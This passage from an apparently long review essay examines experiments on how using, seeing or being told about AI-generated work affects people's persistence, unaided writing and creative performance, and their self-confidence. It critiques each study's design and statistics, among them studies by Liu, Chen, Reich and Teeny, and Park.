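Wu and colleagues' participants became bored after using AI, when they went back to working without it. The contrast between the two tasks, which Wu and colleagues mention, explains this better than the loss of stimulating work. Writing an email without AI takes no longer than before, but it feels slower to someone who has just produced one in seconds. Wu and colleagues also suggest that AI takes over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the parts that make it stimulating, but this would explain boredom during AI use rather than after it.

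If contrast is the cause, the boredom may fade after an hour of ordinary work, or it may return every time a person stops using the tool. Wu and colleagues advise managers to schedule demanding solo work early in the day and AI-supported work later. This postpones the uncomfortable switch back to solo work until the next morning, when the effect of the contrast may have worn off.

### Giving up sooner

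Bored or discouraged people may also stop trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, using fractions and reading questions, which are very different from creative work but easy to score.

In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, people solved 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI already had each problem and its solution, so people could get the solution just by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone had to work on three more problems alone. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group, and skipped 20%, compared with 11%. There was no penalty for skipping or for a wrong answer, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of people's willingness to try.

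The way the researchers selected participants exaggerated the gap. They dropped anyone who failed to solve at least three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass this test without knowing how to do fractions. The final analysis left out 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 in the AI group, so the AI group probably kept more people who were weak at fractions.

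Liu and colleagues noticed the problem and ran a second, larger experiment in which everyone took a short test before the AI appeared. Among the 585 people kept in the analysis, those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who had not. The gap was six points (95% interval about one to 12), down from 17 in the first experiment. The difference in skipping (10% against 7%) could easily be due to chance.

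A third experiment used reading practice questions for the SAT, a US college entrance exam. After using the AI for five questions, people solved 76% of the next three on their own and skipped 8%. The control group solved 89% and skipped 1%. There is therefore fairly good evidence that using AI makes people do slightly worse right afterwards, but the evidence that it makes them give up is more mixed.

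In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers. They solved 65% of the final fraction problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. The 37 people who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89%. The AI can't have caused their higher score, so they were probably more skilled or more diligent to begin with, even though the short test at the start had not shown a reliable difference. The same may be true of the people who asked for hints, so their advantage over those who asked for answers may not come from using the AI collaboratively.

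Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, faced the same difficulty in a study of logic puzzles. They varied the cost of asking an AI for help, and participants asked more often when the cost was lower. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and those who did more of their own reasoning improved more. The researchers set the cost, but participants chose whether to ask, and someone who finds the puzzles hard has more reason to ask and is also likely to do worse later. The researchers used a statistical model to separate initial ability from later changes, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

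Their results also suggest one way a person could become overconfident. Predictions based on how well people did with AI overestimated how well they would do alone. A writer who judges her ability by the stories she has finished with a chatbot could make the same mistake.

None of the fraction, reading or puzzle experiments centred on confidence. Liu and colleagues propose that people who never struggle with a task alone don't learn what they are capable of, so they give up when they could have succeeded. They also propose a simpler explanation, that AI changes people's idea of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel like more effort. If the first explanation is right, people should underestimate how many problems they could solve, whereas under the second they could predict their scores accurately and still skip problems to avoid the effort. Asking participants to predict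 their scores before the last three problems would have helped to distinguish the two.

### Eight weeks of essays

The sessions above lasted half an hour at most. In *Layer-sensitive cognitive offloading in generative AI-assisted writing*, Chen (2026) followed 168 Chinese undergraduates through an eight-week course in academic writing in English. The students wrote an essay without AI at the start, three assignments during the course and another essay without AI in week 8.

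Two classes never used AI. Two had "open" access to ChatGPT with GPT-5.3 and could ask it for anything, including whole arguments. The other two had "bounded" access, which let students ask for brainstorming questions, alternative outlines, weaknesses in a draft or help with local wording, but not for complete paragraphs, thesis statements, counterarguments or full rewrites. These students also had to record whether they accepted, changed or rejected each suggestion, and why. Two raters scored the quality of the essays without knowing which class each came from.

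| Average writing quality (1 to 5) | No AI | Bounded AI | Open AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the course, without AI | 3.22 | 3.25 | 3.20 |
| Three assignments, with any AI allowed | 3.57 | 3.83 | 4.02 |
| Week 8, without AI | 3.66 | 3.88 | 3.59 |

Students with open access wrote the best essays while they had the AI and the worst ones without it. Their unaided writing still improved by 0.39 points over the course, compared with 0.44 for students without AI and 0.63 for students with bounded access. At most, then, open access made students improve less than they otherwise would have, and most of the gap in week 8 came from how well the bounded group did.

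The disadvantage of open access looks larger for what Chen calls higher-order thinking, which includes depth of argument and use of evidence. Scores rose by 0.26 points with open access, 0.44 without AI and 0.62 with bounded access. This fits with how the students used the AI. By one measure, those with open access incorporated 43% of the AI's text into their essays, compared with 19% in the bounded group. The two groups also differed more in their reliance on AI for ideas and reasoning than for grammar and vocabulary.

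Chen assigned whole classes to each kind of access, so the study compares six classes rather than 168 individual students, and one unusually keen class could shift the result. In Chen's adjusted estimates, bounded access had better results than open access on all four outcomes in week 8, but the p-values range from 0.050 to 0.063 in tests that account for the small number of classes. Two teachers each taught one class with each kind of access, so a better teacher is unlikely to explain the difference.

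Besides being limited in what they could ask for, the bounded group had to justify their decisions in writing, and they spent about nine minutes longer than the open group actively drafting each essay. Any of these differences could have helped. A novelist can copy their approach without knowing which one mattered, but someone designing a writing tool needs to know, because it is much easier to build a tool that won't write paragraphs than one that makes people reflect.

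Chen measured writing self-efficacy at the start, when the groups were nearly equal, and used it only to adjust the later comparisons. We therefore don't know whether the students with open access noticed they had fallen behind, or whether writing better essays made the bounded group more confident.

### When a rewrite teaches something

People don't necessarily learn less when AI does more of the work. In the second study in *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), 2,238 people took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as "less is more". Some then practised by rewriting a cover letter alone, some practised with an AI tool that instantly rewrote it according to the principles, and some didn't practise. Finally, everyone rewrote a new letter without AI.

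When writing without AI, people who had practised with it wrote letters that were 0.38 standard deviations better than those of people who had practised alone, although they had typed about a quarter as much during practice. A day later, again without AI, the advantage was 0.41 standard deviations. Most people who saw a description of the experiment predicted that practising alone would lead to better letters.

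In another experiment, people who only looked at a letter the AI had rewritten improved as much as people who practised with the tool. They seem to have learned from the example. Lira and colleagues' participants had just read the principles, so they knew what to look for when they saw a cluttered letter become a clear one. Liu and colleagues' participants, by contrast, could get the answer to a fraction problem without looking at how to reach it.

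Lira and colleagues scored the letters in a way that favours this kind of learning, because raters judged how well each letter followed the same five principles the AI applied. In a third study, people who had practised with AI scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than people who had received feedback from professional editors, but other raters were no more likely to offer them a hypothetical interview. In the second study, the AI group won more of these interviews than people who had practised alone (54% of comparisons against 50%), which is a modest benefit.

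People who had practised with AI became better at writing cover letters, but their confidence barely changed. After the test, they rated their own writing skill about the same as the other groups rated theirs, with differences of at most 0.10 standard deviations. Each group had over 700 people, enough to detect a large change.

Watching an expert who makes the task look easy may have done little for the participants' confidence, as with Bandura's phobic patients. If so, AI examples could improve a writer's skill without raising her self-efficacy. They could also be less useful to a poet than to a job applicant, because following five principles isn't enough to make a good poem, and a poet may not want the habits she picks up from an AI.

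### Ideas without the AI

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest tests of creative ability. In the first experiment, 460 people thought up creative uses for three everyday objects, such as a shoe or a bottle. GPT-4o gave one group seven ideas for each object and another group seven strategies for finding their own. A third group got no help. Everyone then played the computer game Snake for a minute before thinking up uses for a new object without help.

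In the last round, people who had received strategies were less original than people who had never had help, and their ideas were more alike. People who had received ready-made ideas were about as original as the unaided group. One might have expected the strategies to help and the ready-made ideas to harm.

The second experiment had 640 participants and used puzzles with a single answer. For example, people saw "shelf", "log" and "worm" and had to find "book", which goes with all three. One group saw GPT-4o's answers in the first three rounds, and another saw words associated with each clue but no answer. Once the AI was taken away, the share of puzzles solved was 10.6 percentage points lower among people who had seen the associations than among people who had worked alone throughout (95% interval 2.7 to 18.6). People who had seen the answers did not do reliably worse.

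This casts doubt on the idea that guidance is always safer than answers. But the guidance in these experiments was a block of text that people had to read under a time limit of one minute for each word puzzle and two for each object. They couldn't ask it questions or wait until they were stuck to read it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the extra reading may have tired people out. Chen's students had weeks to work with their guidance and chose what to ask, so both results may be right.

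Participants also rated their own creativity before and after the tasks by completing the sentence "I am more creative than X% of humans". In both experiments the average fell in every group, including the people who never saw any AI, so the tasks themselves seem to lower people's self-ratings. But on the word puzzles, the average fell more than twice as far among people who had received guidance as among people who had worked alone. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the guidance undermined participants' confidence. The effect may have been indirect, because the guided group also solved fewer puzzles in the last rounds and people usually notice when they fail to solve a puzzle.

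Lee, Lira and Kumar and their colleagues all asked people about their own ability after the AI was taken away, but they used different tasks and questions, and the results were mixed. Lee and colleagues asked about doing a task without AI, and confidence was lower after people had pasted text for work. Lira and colleagues asked about writing skill, and confidence was unchanged after people had practised cover letters with a rewriting tool. Kumar and colleagues asked about creativity compared with other people, and confidence was lower after people had read hints for word puzzles, though that rating could change because a person's opinion of other people changes.

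*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) tracked people's unaided ideas for longer than the other experiments here. It reports a seven-day laboratory study with a follow-up after 30 days, in which 61 students did creative tasks with or without ChatGPT. Those who used it did better over five days, but were back at their starting level when they worked without it on day 7 and day 30. The paper concludes that ChatGPT "boxes human creative capability in the long run", but the return to the starting level suggests that these students neither lost nor gained ability. The stronger evidence of harm is that their ideas became more alike and stayed that way after they stopped using ChatGPT.

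How much the results from fractions and emails apply to creative work depends on why people did worse. If working alone feels slow after working with AI, songwriters should be affected as much as people doing arithmetic, and perhaps more, since a song takes longer and offers more chances to give up. But a songwriter usually wants to finish the song, whereas Liu and colleagues' participants had nothing to gain by persisting with a fraction.

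Lost confidence could be harder to repair in creative work. Liu and colleagues' participants saw the right answer whenever they gave a wrong one, so a person who underestimated herself could find out within minutes. But someone who has stopped trusting her own descriptions can write a good one without knowing it. Wen and colleagues used a year-long survey to look for lost confidence among employees who depend on AI, but the experiments that took the AI away asked people about their confidence only within a single session.

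## Experiments in which people only see or are told about AI work

People come across AI's work even when they don't use AI themselves. Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, asked 150 social media users how much of what they saw there came from AI. The users' average estimates were 42% of the visual art and 29% of the humour. A writer who scrolls past an AI story may compare herself with it and feel more or less able than before, even though it gave her no help.

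In these experiments, researchers show everyone the same piece of work and vary only what they say about its author. Writing with AI changes the quality of the work, the effort and the number of decisions left to the writer all at once. Changing only what people are told keeps these the same, so any difference between the groups must come from what people believe about the author.

### The same joke by two authors

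Reich and Teeny ran seven main experiments and four supplementary ones, with 6,801 people in total, mostly in the US. In the main experiments, each person saw one piece of work and was told either that a generative AI had made it or that another survey taker had. They then rated from 1 to 7 how far they thought they could have made a better one.

| What people saw | Confidence, AI label | Confidence, human label | Difference in standard deviations |
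|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about an antidepressant | 3.71 | 3.24 | 0.27 |
| Pencil drawing | 4.07 | 3.00 | 0.56 |
| Poem | 3.74 | 2.91 | 0.49 |
| Short story about rain | 5.00 | 3.90 | 0.67 |
| Cartoon caption | 3.77 | 3.05 | 0.45 |
| Weak or funny cartoon caption | 3.61 | 3.19 | 0.24 |
| The rain story again | 5.36 | 4.37 | 0.62 |
| Factual paragraph about rain | 3.05 | 3.03 | about 0 |

The first five experiments had about 400 people each, and the sixth and seventh had about 800 each. The seventh covers the last two rows. People were more confident of beating AI at every kind of creative work, even when the "AI" poem was really by Robert Frost.

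In the first story experiment, people also thought they would get a chance to write a story of their own. Of those who believed AI had written the rain story, 23.5% said they wanted to write one, compared with 14.5% of those who believed a person wrote it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 17 percentage points. Those who said yes could still leave without writing anything.

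In the first caption experiment, everyone wrote a caption for the same cartoon. People who had seen a caption labeled as AI-written rated their own captions as funnier than other participants rated theirs (3.52 against 3.16), but three raters who didn't know who had seen which label found the two groups' captions about equally funny (1.92 against 1.98). Teeny told Waikar, in an article for Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, that showing people AI content gets them started but may not change the result.

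### More confident than whom?

None of the main experiments included a group that saw nothing, or saw the work without a label. We therefore can't tell whether the AI label raised people's confidence or the human label lowered it. Suppose someone would normally give herself a 4 for her chances of writing a better poem than a typical survey taker. If she reads a good poem and learns that another survey taker wrote it, she might drop to 3. If she learns that AI wrote it, she might stay at 4. Her confidence would then be higher with the AI label than with the human label, but no higher than usual.

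This matters for Reich and Teeny's suggestion, based on their results, that teachers could show students AI essays to get them started. On their evidence, an AI essay may discourage students less than another student's essay would. Whether showing an AI essay is better than showing none is a separate question.

The wording of the confidence question is also a problem, because a person can become surer that she could write a better joke either by thinking more of herself or by thinking less of the joke. People's ratings of their own captions are less open to this objection, and the difference in those ratings was only 0.22 standard deviations, about half the difference on the usual question. Reich and Teeny also report supplementary studies in which people rated their ability without comparing it with the author's, and the AI label still led to higher ratings.

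Even those ratings could partly reflect contrast with what people had just seen. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* reports a similar effect when people judge others' work. A painting labelled as human-made can seem more creative beside one labelled as AI-made.

### Does AI have to seem less talented?

Dolan (2025), in *Artificial confidence?*, a news report on the research, wrote that the effect was strongest among people who believed the AI was less talented. The journal article reports a mediation analysis and doesn't divide people by how highly they thought of AI. Participants rated the author's ability as well as their own, and they rated the AI lower than a person for creative work. Those who rated the author lower were also more confident that they could do better.

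The estimated share of the label's effect explained by people's ratings of the author's ability ranges from about a tenth in the first story experiment to just over half in the second caption experiment. Some people may have decided first that they could do better and then rated the author lower to match.

Two of the supplementary experiments, with 800 people each, give firmer evidence because Reich and Teeny varied how talented the author seemed. They described the AI or human author as having more or less emotional depth in one experiment and more or less authenticity in the other. People felt less confident when the author was described as deeper or more authentic, and this was equally true for AI and human authors.

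The results for the factual paragraph fit this pattern too. People rated AI and a survey taker about equally good at writing one (5.04 and 5.19), and the label made no difference to their confidence.

### What happens as AI gets better

If people compare themselves with whoever they think made the work, the advantage of the AI label should shrink as AI's reputation improves, and reverse once people think AI is the better writer. Reich and Teeny collected their data between June 2024 and February 2025, when many people had good reason to find AI's jokes poor. In the poem experiment, people who knew more about AI or had seen more of its output were no less confident after reading the "AI" poem. But people can be familiar with AI's poems and still dislike them.

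In the second caption experiment, half of the participants saw a weak caption ("Back up, cat") and half saw one that people in a pretest had found much funnier. The funnier caption lowered confidence by 1.40 points, while the AI label raised it by 0.42 points compared with the human label. The two effects were roughly independent, so a funny caption from AI would leave people about a point less confident than a weak one from a person. As AI's work improves, its quality could easily lower people's confidence more than the AI label raises it.

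In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers, nearly all from leading US creative writing programmes, imitate the styles of 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. AI models did the same task, and the writers then judged pairs of passages without knowing which ones AI had written. When the models worked only from a prompt with examples, the writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon trained GPT-4o further on an author's complete books, the writers preferred the AI passage in 62% of pairs.

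A few weeks later, 21 of the writers learned in interviews which passages had come from AI. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some began to question their own expertise. One felt "pretty horrified". They had praised the passages before they knew AI wrote them, so they couldn't dismiss the work as easily as someone who is told first.

The interviews probably exaggerate the harm, however. Beforehand, each writer received 15 pairs of passages. In ten, a judge had preferred the AI's passage to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred the AI's passage to a colleague's. The writers saw none of the many pairs in which human writing had won. Learning that judges had preferred another person's work to hers ten times might shake a writer too, but Chakrabarty and Dhillon had no comparison group to test this. They also asked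 mainly about confidence in judging writing, which a writer could lose without doubting that she can finish her novel.

Comparison with a stronger AI may not discourage everyone. For *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI*, Wang, Liu and Huang (2026) surveyed 507 journalism and communication students in China. Those who compared their abilities with AI's more often were more anxious that it would replace them, but also more motivated to learn to use it. The survey can't show which came first, and it measured how much students compared themselves with AI, not whether they thought AI was better than them.

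None of these later studies repeats the label experiment with people who think AI is the better writer. Researchers could easily do this now by asking people how good they think AI is at writing stories, then showing them a story under either label a week later.

### Slogans about drinking water

In another label experiment, people became slightly less willing to contribute when they thought AI had done the creative work. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, showed 1,511 people in the US and 2,117 in the Netherlands three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. They told half the participants that AI marketing software had written the slogans, and the other half that a marketing professional had. Everyone rated the slogans and could then suggest one of their own.

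People also rated how meaningful they found the task, from 1 to 7, before and after seeing the slogans. With both countries combined, the AI label lowered the change in this rating by 0.09 points, or 0.07 standard deviations. The effect was not statistically significant in either country alone.

About 26% of people suggested a slogan, and the AI label reduced that share by 3.4 percentage points (95% interval roughly 0.7 to 6.1). Nikolova and colleagues describe this as a sizeable drop of 13%. The drop is about 0.08 standard deviations, similar to the effect on meaning. It looks much larger mainly because they express it as a percentage of a small baseline.

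Most of the drop in suggestions came from the Netherlands, where it was over four percentage points. In the US it was less than one point and could easily be due to chance. The difference between the countries could also be due to chance, so there is little reason to look for an explanation in Dutch culture.

The result is hard to reconcile with Reich and Teeny's finding that more people wanted to write a story after reading one labelled as AI-written. Participants in the slogan experiment also thought less of AI. The AI label lowered their trust in the author's ability by 0.38 points out of 5, and they rated the same slogans as slightly less creative and persuasive. The human author was described as a professional, which should have made the comparison with a person more daunting than in Reich and Teeny's experiments. If willingness to write depended only on how people compared themselves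 with the author, participants should have written more slogans when they saw the AI label.

One likely reason for the difference is that people consider whether their contribution is needed as well as whether it would be good. A person may be sure she could write a better slogan and still not bother, because hers doesn't seem to be needed when the campaign gets its slogans from software. Nikolova and colleagues suggest something similar, but they didn't measure confidence and say that their design can't separate the possible reasons. Reich and Teeny's participants had also just rated whether they could write a better story, which may have made some of them want to prove it. And it takes less effort to agree to write a story than to think up a slogan.

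Nikolova and colleagues discuss an experiment by Abel and Johnson that found the opposite effect. People who thought ChatGPT had written a short story later typed about 19% more words in a transcription task than people who thought a person had written it. Only those who chose to continue to the transcription task did it, and copying text requires no ideas, so the result is weak evidence about whether people would write their own stories.

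### Why help from AI can still lower confidence

Experiments in which people make something with AI often find the opposite of Reich and Teeny's result. In *The Neurophysiological Paradox of AI-Induced Frustration*, people's confidence in solving problems creatively fell from 4.10 to 3.67 after they created something with AI, while the control group's hardly changed. *When AI Sparks Less* (Endres, Schöttl and Baisch, 2026), an experiment with 82 people, found that using AI lowered how skilled and creative people thought they were, but not how well they thought they had done. Faiella and colleagues also found that people feel less creative when they use AI, according to PsyPost, and confidence can fall during a single session of writing with it.

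These findings are compatible with Reich and Teeny's because the experiments made different comparisons. Reich and Teeny compared people who saw "AI" work with people who saw "human" work. The other experiments compared people who used AI with people who worked without it, or compared the same people before and after using AI. Both results could be right if seeing a peer's good story lowers a writer's confidence a lot and using AI lowers it a little.

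There may also be a psychological reason. Someone who reads a joke she thinks is weak can easily imagine doing better, but someone who watches a chatbot smooth out her clumsy paragraph sees that her own version is worse, and she can't attribute the difference to a better subject or a luckier idea. *Generative AI Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (2026) found that general creative self-efficacy fell by 0.54 points among people who designed with AI, relative to those who didn't. The paper suggests a similar explanation, that working beside a capable system raises people's standards for what counts as creative, but it didn't measure those standards.

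This explanation is an inference, and some of the evidence fits it badly. If it were right, the design students who thought ChatGPT's ideas were worse than their own should have felt better about themselves. It also doesn't easily explain why the professionals who used AI collaboratively stayed confident. Losing control of the work, or contributing little of one's own to it, may therefore matter more than the comparison.

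A direct test would have participants write a paragraph, then randomly assign them to watch AI improve their own paragraph, watch it improve a stranger's, read a weak paragraph by AI, or see nothing. Before and after, they would rate how well they could write the next paragraph alone. If comparison explains the conflicting results, confidence should fall most among people who watched AI improve their own paragraph and rise among those who read the weak one.

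## Records of people writing with AI

Most of the experiments so far asked people about their confidence only once or twice, so they can't show when in the session any drop occurred. Some researchers log every request people send to the AI and every change they make to the text, and a few also collect ratings during the writing. The writers mostly chose what to ask for, which makes these records more realistic but also makes it hard to separate the effects of AI from the reasons people used it.

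### A quarter of the writers lost most of the confidence

Park and colleagues kept the most detailed record of confidence. Their 302 participants were native English speakers who had used a chatbot in the past month. They had 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words on a question from a US high-school exam. They could ask GPT-4.1 for any kind of help, and the writers of the best tenth of the essays earned double pay. After each reply from the AI, participants rated their confidence in writing without it and their trust in it, both from 1 to 7.

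Unaided confidence fell by 0.115 points per exchange on average, while trust rose by 0.111. Over a session of average length (4.67 exchanges), confidence would fall by about 0.54 points and trust would rise by about 0.52. These figures come from a statistical model that allows for differences between people. The plain average of all the changes in confidence was a drop of 0.16 points per exchange, or about 0.75 per session.

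Few writers actually lost half a point, though.

| Confidence during the session | Share of writers | Average at the start | Average over the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 56.6% | 6.04 | 5.95 |
| Fell | 27.5% | 6.00 | 3.70 |
| Fell, then recovered | 10.9% | 6.12 | 5.04 |
| Rose | 4.0% | not given | not given |
| Rose, then fell back | 1.0% | not given | not given |

Park and colleagues counted only changes of two points or more, so the writers whose confidence fell would by themselves lower the average for all 302 writers by at least 0.55 points, about the whole fall in the model. Over the session, these writers averaged 2.3 points below their starting level, more than four times the typical fall, and they probably ended lower still. It therefore seems more useful to ask why some people lost a lot of confidence than to suppose that AI lowers everyone's confidence a little. Starting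 confidence doesn't explain the difference, because the three largest groups began about equally confident.

The recovery group is less certain. Given the measurement error Park and colleagues estimated, someone whose confidence never changed would have roughly a 3% chance of giving any one rating two points below her first. A person who gives ten ratings has many more chances to do this than one who gives two, so some of the 33 people who "recovered" may not have lost any confidence. Anyone who sent only one request couldn't have been in this group, because she gave only one rating after the start.

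### Asking for edits and asking for feedback

If the writer with the railway station asks a chatbot to polish her paragraph, she gets a new one back and mainly has to decide whether to use it. If she instead asks what is weak about the paragraph, the chatbot might answer that the porter appears too late. She then has to decide whether she agrees, where he should appear and how to word it. If the paragraph improves, she can take much of the credit, and according to Bandura, a success does more for self-efficacy when people credit themselves.

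Park and colleagues sorted the 1,410 requests in their study by purpose. Writers whose confidence fell used a larger share of their requests for direct edits than writers whose confidence stayed stable. They also more often asked for an edit right after asking for a draft or another edit. Writers whose confidence recovered used a larger share of their requests for feedback than those whose confidence fell.

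The finished essays of writers whose confidence fell used more of the AI's wording, and were closer in meaning to its replies, than those of writers whose confidence stayed stable. The stable writers reported the most ownership and agency. Writers whose confidence recovered reported more ownership than those whose confidence fell, but not reliably more agency.

The groups did not differ reliably in how often they asked the AI for a draft. This fits poorly with the idea that people lose confidence by handing over the work, because a writer who asks for a whole draft hands over much more than one who asks for an edit.

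The evidence on feedback is also thin. Writers asked for it only 105 times, about one request for every three participants, compared with 305 requests for edits. Writers who recovered didn't ask for feedback reliably more often than stable writers. The two categories also overlap somewhat, because Park and colleagues counted requests for "guidance to improve their writing" as edits. "How could I make this stronger?" might count as a request for an edit, while "What do you think?" would count as a request for feedback.

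### Did the edits lower confidence?

Park and colleagues suggest that every fluent reply confirms to people that the AI is competent, while little confirms their own competence. That is plausible, but the study had no group that wrote without AI. A timed essay on an unfamiliar question can lower a person's confidence by itself, as Kumar and colleagues' tasks lowered people's self-ratings even without AI. A writer with five minutes left may also doubt that she can finish alone, yet think no less of her writing.

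Park and colleagues also changed the confidence question during the study. Before the session, they asked people how confident they were about doing "academic English writing tasks" on their own, but during it they asked about this particular essay. Someone might rate herself 6 for academic writing in general and 4 for this essay from the start. If she still answered 4 at the end, Park and colleagues would count her as having lost confidence, even if the AI had no effect on her.

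They could partly check this by sorting people again, starting from the first rating about the essay. But people gave that rating after the AI's first reply, so the check would miss any confidence they lost when they read that reply.

Low confidence may also lead people to ask for edits. Writers were less confident in exchanges where they asked for edits than in those where they asked for ideas, information or feedback. Park and colleagues say that heavy editing may both reflect low confidence and reinforce it. Their data included the order of ratings and requests, so they could have tested whether confidence tended to drop before or after an edit request, but they only compared the two within the same exchange. An article in Stuff (2026) describes students who turned to AI when they felt stuck while writing. One explained, "I used a lot of AI because I was struggling."

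*An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (Jelson, Manesh and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence on whether low confidence comes before AI use, because it measured confidence first. In the study, 77 US college students rated their writing self-efficacy and then wrote an essay about automation, with GPT-3.5 available in another tab. Less confident students sent more requests. In the statistical model, each extra point of self-efficacy on the seven-point scale was associated with 23% fewer requests overall, 44% fewer requests to review existing text, and 61% fewer requests to put the student's own idea into words. Self-efficacy was not reliably associated with how often students asked for ideas or whole passages.

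People who doubt their wording may well ask for more help with it. But the study can't show whether less confident students prefer edits to feedback, because its reviewing category included proofreading, rewriting and feedback.

The model probably also overstates the certainty of the link, because it assumes that the variance of the number of requests is about equal to its mean. *NIRVANA* (Jelson, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same students, reports a mean of 4.51 requests and a standard deviation of 5.11, or a variance of about 26. Correcting for this could more than double the margins of error, and the link with the total number of requests might then no longer be statistically significant.

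To test whether edits lower confidence, researchers could have people draft an essay alone and rate their confidence in finishing it. They could then randomly assign each person an AI that only edits, an AI that only gives feedback, or no AI. Chen's classes with bounded access came fairly close to the feedback condition, but Chen didn't measure changes in the students' confidence.

### Writers who trusted the AI lost less

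Writers' confidence fell while their trust in the AI rose, but in Park and colleagues' model, the writers who trusted the AI more lost less confidence. This counts against the idea that people come to trust the AI at the expense of their confidence in themselves.

At the average trust rating of 6.00, confidence fell by 0.115 points per exchange. Each extra point of trust made the fall 0.038 points smaller. Over 4.67 exchanges, a writer whose trust stayed at 7 would lose about 0.36 points of confidence, while one whose trust stayed at 4 would lose about 0.89. This is the opposite of what we would expect if trust displaced self-belief.

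Park and colleagues suggest that trust may act as a buffer. Perhaps a writer who expects good help feels calmer about the parts she finds hard. But a session that is going well could also raise ratings of both trust and confidence, without either affecting the other. People also gave the two ratings together, so anyone who tends to choose high ratings would look both trusting and confident.

The 15.6% of writers whose trust in the AI rose had similar levels of ownership and agency to the 76.5% whose trust was stable, and they used similar amounts of the AI's text. They had also started with much less trust (4.00 against 5.96), so they were largely catching up with everyone else.

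### Counting who wrote the words

Jelson and colleagues released the 77 students' records as a public dataset with a tool for replaying each session. It covers every keystroke, every request and everything students pasted from ChatGPT. Students could use the AI as they liked, and six didn't use it at all. Jelson and colleagues calculated two ratios for each student:

Contribution ratio = the student's own words in the final essay / all words in the final essay

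Edit ratio = (words typed + words deleted) / (words typed + words deleted + words pasted from ChatGPT)

Suppose a student types 400 words, has ChatGPT rewrite them, deletes her own version and pastes in the new 400-word one. Her contribution ratio is 0 because none of her typed words remain. Her edit ratio is 800/1,200, or 0.67. If she had asked for an essay and pasted it in without writing anything herself, both ratios would be 0.

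Jelson and colleagues used the ratios to sort students into four groups.

| Group | Students | Contribution ratio | Edit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead authors | 37 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Collaborators | 15 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Drafters | 11 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Vibe writers | 14 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Lead authors felt more ownership of their essays than collaborators and vibe writers did. Comparing drafters with vibe writers could help explain why, because drafters had usually written a draft of their own before replacing most of it with ChatGPT's text. If people feel ownership because of effort, drafters should feel more of it than vibe writers. If they feel it because the words are theirs, the two groups should feel about the same. The difference between them wasn't statistically significant, but with only 11 drafters and 14 vibe writers, even a fairly large one could have gone undetected.

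Students who sent the AI more requests did not reliably feel less ownership of their essays. This makes sense, because one student can ask ten questions about facts and spelling and still write every sentence, while another can get a whole essay with one request.

### A course that allowed half

Students at Boston University used much less AI text than the rules permitted. Madsen Hardy, Fassihi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use in College Writing Classes*, studied six classes in introductory writing and research. The instructors gave students ChatGPT Plus, taught them various ways to use it, and let them use it to write up to 50% of each major assignment. Students had to put AI-generated text in blue. In the 50 papers students shared with the researchers, 8.2% of the words were blue. About half of the papers had no blue text, and in the rest the share was 13.2%.

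By comparison, the average student in the NIRVANA data pasted in about 41% of the final essay. One likely reason for the gap is that the NIRVANA students got no grade, only a one-in-five chance of a $10 gift card, whereas the Boston students were graded and had spent a term discussing AI's strengths and weaknesses. Madsen Hardy and colleagues conclude that students use AI selectively when instructors teach them about it, but they had no comparison class without the lessons. The students had also signed up knowing that the course encouraged experiments with AI, and only 50 of the 89 agreed to share their papers.

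The two figures also measure different things. The Boston students didn't have to mark text that ChatGPT had only helped them revise, and revision was the most common kind of request, making up 24.5% of the 290 requests in the chat logs that students shared. If a student wrote 400 words, had ChatGPT rewrite them and pasted in the result, she would be counted as contributing none of the final essay in the NIRVANA data, but in Boston she might not have marked any of it as AI-written.

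The 8.2% also depends on students' honesty, since nobody checked their markings against the chats. The instructors had discussed drafts with students individually and saw no reason to suspect much under-reporting, but they also graded the students.

Even a small share of a paper's words can include important decisions. Half of the blue text discussed, analysed or drew together material, which is much of what a research paper is for. A student who writes nine pages of background and pastes in one page of argument from an AI may have let it do the part she most needed to think through.

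### Stories and marketing copy

Of these records, the closest to creative work is Jo and Raghavan's *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), in which 100 people each wrote a story of 250 to 350 words with GPT-5 mini. They first had up to five minutes to plan the story without AI, and then had to send the AI at least one request. Despite having just made their own plans, 91% asked for at least one complete draft.

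People rarely used the AI's drafts unchanged. They edited them and asked for new versions that better fitted their preferences. The drafts were very similar, and many opened with "I woke up". The final stories varied more than the drafts, but on most measures they varied less than stories by people who had no AI.

Jo and Raghavan also varied what people could earn a bonus for. Half entered a competition that rewarded the most original stories, while the other half aimed for a good grade on organisation and technique. Those rewarded for originality copied less of the AI's text word for word, but spent up to 50% more time writing requests to it. They also copied less in a second experiment, in which people wrote a sales pitch for a camera. So how much people copy depends partly on what they expect to gain, and heavy copying doesn't by itself suggest that they have lost confidence in their own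 ability.

In the three studies that recorded both kinds of request, people asked for edits far more often than for feedback. The ratio was 2.9 to 1 in Park and colleagues' essays, about 2.5 to 1 in Boston, and 2.7 to 1 for the stories, where the category closest to feedback also includes other help with the story. If asking for feedback does protect confidence, most people are missing that benefit.

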